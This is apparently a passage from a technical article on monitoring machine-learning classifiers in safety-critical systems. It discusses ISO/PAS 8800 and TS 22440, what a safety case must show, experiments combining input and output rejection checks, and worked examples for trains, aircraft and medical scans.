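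For redundant models, ISO/IEC recommend diversity in the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. To rule out common-cause failures between redundant networks, TR 5469 suggests verification, validation and simulation. These methods provide useful evidence, but a simulation can reveal a shared weakness only under conditions someone thought to simulate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains how it complements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera performs poorly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on training data, verification, safety measures during operation and assurance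 arguments for AI systems.

Scholz and colleagues combine the three into one development process. Engineers decide on redundancy and safety mechanisms while designing the whole system, before they design the learned component. After release, they monitor the component's performance and reassess the safety assumptions after any update to the model. Terrosi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the monitor's coverage should be one of those assumptions.

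ISO/IEC are also preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to the project page for the planned German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes guidance on the same subjects. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples. The specification was still a draft in April 2026, when the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed.

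### What a safety case must show about a monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a Simplex-style system with conventional backup software but no separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen would require evidence for three claims:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
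- The conventional software can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can cause the conventional software to fail.

Bloomfield and colleagues add "defeaters", which are possible reasons to doubt such claims. One is that the component and its guard may perform poorly in the same situations or depend on the same satellite positioning. Engineers can give the guard different input data or its own computer. They can also accept some dependence and allow for it when they calculate their confidence in the system. For the sign reader, this would mean stating the miss rate in fog separately instead of only including it in an average.

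Engineers need to test a check on many errors to show that it rarely misses one. If the check catches all n errors in a test, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of such errors, provided that the errors are independent and typical. To show a miss rate below 1% in fog, they need a test in which the check catches all of about 300 errors made in fog. If the component misreads one foggy sign in a hundred, that test needs about 30,000 labelled images of foggy signs. A better component makes fewer errors, so engineers need more images to test its check.

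The safety case must also remain valid when the component changes. Bloomfield and colleagues expect engineers to test that a retrained component performs as well as the old one. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, C5 would have passed such a test against C2, although the complete car had become less safe. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the component and the monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than assessing them separately. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest releasing an update to a few vehicles first, so that problems appear there before it reaches the whole fleet.

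Miss rates for each condition could reduce this work. If the sign reader's check still misses 10% of errors in clear weather and 60% in fog after retraining, engineers need only count the new errors in each condition to calculate the new coverage. However, retraining may also remove the errors that are easier to detect within each condition, and the rest may be harder to detect. The engineers would still have to test the check on a sample of the new errors to see whether its miss rates have changed.

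## What each pattern catches and what it costs

Separate miss rates for each condition also help engineers choose a mitigation, because the three patterns are weak against different causes of error. The table compares their usual forms.

| | Self-monitoring | Self-checking | Self-protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Inputs, internal values or running conditions | One answer and the evidence for it | Whether an input, internal value or output is within a limit |
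| Errors caught | Those caused by new or changed conditions | Those where the component is undecided or a second opinion differs | Those that cross a limit, even confident ones |
| Errors missed | Most errors on ordinary inputs | Confident errors that any second opinion shares | Wrong answers within the limits |
| Typical trigger | Too great a distance from the training data | A low score or a disagreement | A broken rule |
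| Added delay | Almost none for a position check, many seconds for a long window of inputs | Almost none for a confidence threshold, 35 milliseconds or more for SelfChecker | Usually almost none |
| Added computation | Little for activation ranges, a further network for some input checks | Almost none for a threshold, about 15 extra runs for repeated sampling | Little for fixed rules, roughly 1% to 24% for Anthropic's guard classifiers |
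| Access to internals | Only for activation monitors | Only for checks that read the layers | Only for range restriction |
| Effect on the answer rate | Falls for as long as conditions are unusual | Falls by an amount that depends on the threshold | Falls only when a limit blocks an answer |

Each pattern has a version that needs hardly any computation, so computing time is seldom a reason to leave one out and usually matters less than the answers lost by using it.

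### Six causes of error

| Cause of error | Self-monitoring | Self-checking | Self-protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Often catches it | Often misses it | Depends on the answer |
| Ambiguous familiar input | Misses it | Often catches it | Depends on the answer |
| Gradual drift | Catches it with a long window | Catches some of the resulting errors | Depends on the answer |
| Hardware fault | Catches crashes and delays | Catches it by comparing two units | Removes most of its effect by restricting ranges |
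| Hostile input | Catches crude manipulation | Unreliable | Blocks known attacks and forbidden outputs |
| Confident mistake on an ordinary input | Misses it | Needs a second opinion or a consistency check | Depends on the answer |

"Depends on the answer" means that a limit catches an error only if the wrong answer crosses it. If the sign reader is shown a type of sign introduced after its training, it still outputs a label from its list, and the limit may permit that label. A monitor that compares the image with the training data is more likely to catch the error, whatever the label.

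A worn sign that could read 30 or 80 is the opposite case. The image is sharp and the sign is a familiar type, so a monitor would not flag it. The scores for the two readings may be 0.50 and 0.45, which a confidence threshold catches easily.

A monitor can miss drift if engineers choose the wrong reference. Suppose road signs fade over ten years. A monitor that compares this month's images with last month's will never raise an alarm, because the change each month is tiny. It has to compare this month's images with those from validation. Limits can also become outdated. A following-distance rule that assumes braking at 6 m/s² becomes unsafe as the brakes wear.

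For hardware faults, a watchdog timer is a useful addition to duplicate units and range restrictions. Zoppi and colleagues note that it works with any classifier and adds negligible overhead, but engineers must retune it whenever the hardware changes. It also misses a flipped bit that alters an answer without changing how long the network takes to run.

An attacker can design a sticker for a stop sign that produces a high confidence score and possibly keeps the network's internal values in their normal ranges. Output limits apply however the attacker fooled the network, but an attacker who knows the limits can aim for a harmful answer within them.

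Confident mistakes on ordinary inputs are the hardest case for the first two columns of the table. A "safety cage", as described in Packt's *Probability and software*, can help by using conventional rules to check whether a classification is plausible in its context. Such a cage could keep a car from braking suddenly for a traffic light that the classifier wrongly detects on a highway. But the same rule might make the car ignore a real temporary light at roadworks, so someone has to think of the exceptions it needs.

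### Input and output checks on six datasets

In 2024, Zoppi and colleagues compared input checks, output checks and combinations of the two. Under the working definitions, the input checks are self-monitoring and the output checks are self-checking. Three of the datasets were tables of measurements:

- CICIDS18 contains network traffic, including six kinds of attack.
- MetroPT contains measurements from the air supply units of metro trains, including air and oil leaks.
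- ARANCINO contains data from a connected device, including nine kinds of error.

The classifiers labelled each record as normal or anomalous. To simulate surprises, the researchers removed some anomalies from the training data but kept them in the test data. In MetroPT, for example, the training data included air leaks, but oil leaks appeared only in the test data. These unknown anomalies made up 20% of the test data for CICIDS18, 12% for MetroPT and 8% for ARANCINO.

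The researchers tested three classifiers: logistic regression, which combines the features in one formula, and random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. An input check was a simpler classifier, either a single decision tree or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), that sorted records into known and unknown. The system withheld answers for records classified as unknown. An output check withheld an answer if the classifier's highest class probability was below a threshold. One version used a threshold of 0.8 for every classifier, and the other set each classifier's threshold so that about 15% of its answers on validation data fell below it. The combined versions withheld an answer if the record was classified as unknown or the probability was below the threshold.

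The table shows results for the random forest with the decision-tree input check and the separate threshold. Each cell gives the residual error, then the share of answers withheld.

| Dataset | Error rate without checks | Input check | Output check | Either objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 12.33% | 2.38% / 23.14% | 3.90% / 9.71% | 2.25% / 24.45% |
| MetroPT | 12.57% | 0.12% / 12.53% | 11.44% / 3.83% | 0.10% / 15.25% |
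| ARANCINO | 6.34% | 2.54% / 7.92% | 4.58% / 10.09% | 1.64% / 16.44% |

On CICIDS18, the combination cut errors from 12.33% to 2.25% of all records. But it withheld 24.45% of the answers, 59% of which were correct, and about 3% of the answers it released were still wrong.

MetroPT gave the best results. With the decision-tree input check, XGBoost's errors fell from 12.57% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The error rate without checks is close to the 12% share of oil leaks, so the classifiers probably labelled nearly all the oil leaks as normal. If so, a check that recognises oil leaks would catch almost every error.

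On MetroPT, the output check's usefulness depended on the classifier. With the separate threshold, the check caught 71% of logistic regression's errors while withholding 21% of the answers. For XGBoost, it withheld 12.8% of the answers but caught only 9.1% of the errors, fewer than random rejection would have. XGBoost apparently assigned higher confidence to its mistakes than to many of its correct answers.

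### Why the fixed threshold did poorly

On CICIDS18, the fixed threshold of 0.8 caught 93% of logistic regression's errors but withheld most of its answers. For the random forest and XGBoost, it withheld hardly any answers and caught almost none of the errors.

Logistic regression gave many answers a probability between 0.5 (the lowest possible with two labels) and 0.8, while the tree-based classifiers seldom did. If nearly all the trees in a random forest classify an unknown attack as normal, their combined probability is close to 1, although none was trained on such an attack. In a 2025 follow-up, Zoppi and colleagues found an extreme case, a single decision tree that gave every answer a probability of 1, so no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

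Choosing the threshold separately for each classifier corrects for the difference in scale. The share of withheld answers then ranged from 4% to 21%, instead of from almost 0% to 62%. On CICIDS18, the random forest's output check caught 68% of the errors, up from 0.2%, and 87% of its omissions were justified. However, a new threshold can't change the order of the scores, so it didn't help on MetroPT.

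### Results for images

The image datasets were Flower (9 labels), Fruit (24 labels) and STL-10 (10 kinds of everyday object). The classifiers were the established neural networks AlexNet, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Zoppi and colleagues altered 30% of the test images by turning them 90 degrees, shifting their colours or adding noise. The input check was either a separate ResNet50 or a support vector machine, which is a simpler kind of classifier.

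Input checks did worse on images than on tabular data. For InceptionV3 on Fruit, adding an input check to the output check raised the share of errors caught to as much as 86%, but only a quarter of the withheld answers were wrong. For ResNet50 on Flower, 58% of the answers withheld by the output check alone were wrong. That share fell to 36% with the support vector machine added and to 22% with the second ResNet50. The researchers note that an input check withholds many correct answers if the classifier can classify the altered images correctly anyway.

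AlexNet on STL-10 shows that combining checks can increase omissions while making the released answers little more trustworthy, if at all. Without checks, the network was wrong on 40.8% of the images. The output check with the separate threshold roughly halved the errors and reduced correct answers from 59% to 51% of all images. Adding the second ResNet50 as an input check reduced errors to 13.9% and correct answers to 34%. Close to 30% of the released answers were wrong both with the output check alone and with the two checks combined.

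### Did the input checks train on the surprises?

The good results on tabular data depend on how the input checks were trained to recognise unknown data. Decision trees and LDA need examples of each group they learn to separate, so the checks must have been trained on some examples labelled "unknown". Zoppi and colleagues don't say where these came from. If they were the anomalies removed from the classifiers' training data, the input check was trained on information withheld from the classifier, and the comparison makes the check look better than it is. Engineers who had records of oil leaks could train the classifier on them instead.

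The follow-up gives some reason for suspicion. Its input checks for the tables used LDA or another tree-based method, extra trees. With extra trees, the check rejected all the unknown records in MetroPT and 82% of those in ARANCINO. Nearly all of its omissions were unknown records, so it rejected almost no known ones. This would be impressive if the check had never seen such anomalies, but training on them would easily explain it. Oil leaks may also look very different from everything else. Until someone repeats the test with anomalies that are new to both the classifier and the check, the 0.13% is best read as what an input check can achieve with very good information about the anomalies.

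The 2024 experiment also included no gradual drift, hardware faults or deliberate attacks, and it did not test self-protecting limits. The researchers left out watchdog timers because the results would depend on the hardware. They describe the output check's overhead as virtually zero but give no timings. They used default settings for the tabular classifiers and report single values without margins of error, so small differences between two checks mean little.

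### Wider comparisons from the same group

The 2025 follow-up used the same three tables with five classifiers, and three image collections (flowers, facial expressions and food) with four networks. It also added images altered by an attack that changes pixels slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. Zoppi and colleagues found that, for the random forest, the extra-trees input check withheld an answer on 82% to 100% of unknown records, depending on the dataset. The output check, with a threshold of 0.8, did so on 0% to 4%.

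The corresponding figures for images are inconsistent. One input check reportedly rejected 83% to 99% of the unknown images, which made up 20% of the test set. Those rejections alone would withhold about 18% of all answers, but the check's reported average is 3.2%. The study also gives only one rejection rate for all altered images, so it doesn't show how well the checks worked against the attack.

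The follow-up also tested ways of combining several checked classifiers:

- With voting, the system releases an answer only if enough of the classifiers agree. This left the fewest errors overall.
- With recovery blocks, the system tries the classifiers in turn and releases the first answer that passes its check. Engineers should put the most cautious classifier first, since a later one is of no use if the first rarely withholds an answer. In the worst case, the system has to run all of them.
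- With stacking, a further classifier learns to interpret the answers and omissions of the others. On MetroPT it learned that an omission usually meant an anomaly, so it could correct errors as well as withhold them. This works only with two labels, and stacking did not do particularly well on images.

One version of recovery blocks ended with the decision tree that was always certain. On the tables, this version always gave an answer, so it rejected none of the unknown records. Without the tree, the system rejected 48% to 98% of them. A high answer rate can therefore mean that the last classifier answers even when it should reject the record.

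*Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues) also concludes that combining several rejection strategies balances accuracy, omissions and cost well. *Software Architectures for Trustworthy Classifiers* (Khokhar, 2026) reports that such designs caught every wrong answer in some tests. Khokhar and Zoppi both worked on all three earlier studies, so neither work independently confirms those findings.

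### Withholding an answer if either check objects

Suppose the sign reader has an input check and an output check. The input check catches 60% of the reader's errors and raises false alarms on 3% of its correct answers. The output check catches 50% of the errors and raises false alarms on 2% of the correct answers. If the checks are independent, the probability that an error passes both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the pair catches 80% of errors. The probability that a correct answer passes both is 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506, so the pair raises false alarms on 4.94% of correct answers.

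For 10,000 signs, of which the reader gets 500 wrong:

| Rule for withholding | Errors caught | Correct answers withheld | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check objects | 300 | 285 | 94.2% |
| Output check objects | 250 | 190 | 95.6% |
| Either objects | 400 | 469 | 91.3% |
| Both object | 150 | 6 | 98.4% |

Adding the output check to the input check catches another 100 errors but wrongly flags another 184 correct answers. Requiring both checks to flag an answer almost eliminates false alarms but misses 70% of the errors.

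The checks will rarely be independent. If they catch shares c₁ and c₂ of the errors, and both catch the same share c₁₂, then together they catch

c₁ + c₂ − c₁₂.

If the input check catches 60% of errors and the output check catches 50%, together they catch between 60%, when the input check catches everything the output check does, and 100%, when they overlap as little as possible. Their combined false-alarm rate is between 3%, when the output check raises false alarms only where the input check does, and 5%, when their false alarms never coincide. A second check therefore helps most when it catches errors the first misses but raises false alarms on the same inputs. In the worst case, it catches no new errors and all its false alarms are new, so its only effect is to lose more correct answers.

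The random forest's results show how much overlap varies. The expected values in this table assume independence:

| Dataset | Input check catches | Output check catches | Expected for the pair | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 80.7% | 68.4% | 93.9% | 81.8% |
| MetroPT | 99.0% | 9.0% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| ARANCINO | 60.0% | 27.8% | 71.1% | 74.2% |

On CICIDS18, the input check had already caught about 98% of the errors that the output check caught, but more than 90% of the output check's false alarms were on correct answers that the input check had let through. If the sign reader's checks overlapped as much, adding the output check would catch about 4 more errors instead of 100, and the number of correct answers lost would hardly change. A designer who could accept only a few withheld answers on CICIDS18 would do better with the output check alone, which caught 68% of the errors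 while withholding less than 10% of the answers.

On ARANCINO, the input and output checks together did slightly better than they would have if they were independent, probably because the input check caught errors on unknown records while the output check caught errors on familiar ones. Two checks are most likely to beat independence when they are designed for different causes of error.

Two checks of the same kind can miss errors on many of the same inputs, even when they protect different networks. In the 2025 image tests, two networks with output checks had average residual error rates of 5.1% and 6.5%. If these errors were independent, both networks would release a wrong answer on about 0.3% of the images, but they did so on about 4%.

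### A train, an aircraft and a medical classifier

A train can stop, so its designers can accept many omissions and withhold an answer if either check rejects it, but they still have to limit needless stops. Suppose the sign reader, with an answer rate of 91.3%, reads trackside signals ten times a second. If three omissions in a row stop the train, and omissions are independent, it will stop about every three minutes. If it takes five in a row, it will stop about every six hours. Five readings take half a second, which hardly matters to a train that needs a kilometre to stop. Real omissions come in clusters, so stops would be more frequent.

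The checks alone would not make such a train safe. BME's *AIME Towards using ML in critical applications*, a set of lecture slides from Budapest, gives a target of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ faults per hour for SIL 4, the strictest safety level. With both checks, the sign reader still releases wrong answers for 1% of signals. At one signal a minute, that is 0.6 errors an hour, 60 million times the less strict end of the target. Even if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the rate would be 60,000 times too high. The train therefore needs a conventional limit that doesn't rely on the classifier, such as a maximum speed transmitted by trackside equipment. With that limit, the checks mainly prevent unnecessary or confusing commands. A classifier that only schedules maintenance could rely on the checks more heavily, because an omission would just send a technician to look at the equipment.

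An aircraft in flight needs a substitute for every answer its classifier withholds. If the classifier withheld answers as often as the combined checks did on CICIDS18, the aircraft would depend on its backup for about a quarter of its decisions. Zoppi and colleagues suggest recovery blocks for systems that put accuracy first, and input checks for those that can tolerate more omissions. Recovery blocks suit an aircraft because another classifier can often answer when the main one can't. But the last classifier must also be able to withhold its answer, and conventional software must take over when it does.

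Aircraft designers also have more reason to rely on self-monitoring of conditions they can predict. If the weather report for the destination is outside the runway detector's validated range, the crew can plan a different approach long before the detector would have to withhold an answer. Limits on bank angle and descent rate can stay active throughout the flight because they don't block reasonable commands. For the output check, the designers might choose a lenient threshold, or require several low scores in a row, and accept that the check will catch fewer errors.

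When a medical classifier withholds an answer, the scan goes to a human reader, so omissions take up that person's time. If the classifier examines 1,000 scans a day with the sign reader's error rates, the "either objects" rule sends 87 scans to the human reader, 40 of them with wrong answers, and lets another 10 wrong answers through unchecked. If the human reader has time for only 50 scans, the hospital could use the output check alone, which refers 44 scans and lets 25 wrong answers through. A stricter threshold would use up the remaining time.

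The reader will also make mistakes, and the scans that confuse a classifier may be hard for people too. If the reader misjudges 10% of the 40 scans that the classifier got wrong, the total number of errors rises from 10 to 14. At 30%, it rises to 22. Counting every omission as a prevented error would leave out these errors. The hospital should therefore measure the reader's accuracy on the referred scans, which may be much lower than on a normal mix of scans.

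Self-checking suits this work because each scan needs its own decision. Self-monitoring is useful when conditions change for many patients at once, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. Human readers could then examine every scan until engineers have tested the classifier on the new images. A self-protecting rule could cover the cases where a confident mistake would do the most harm. For example, it could prevent the classifier from clearing a patient who has had a tumour before, however high its score.
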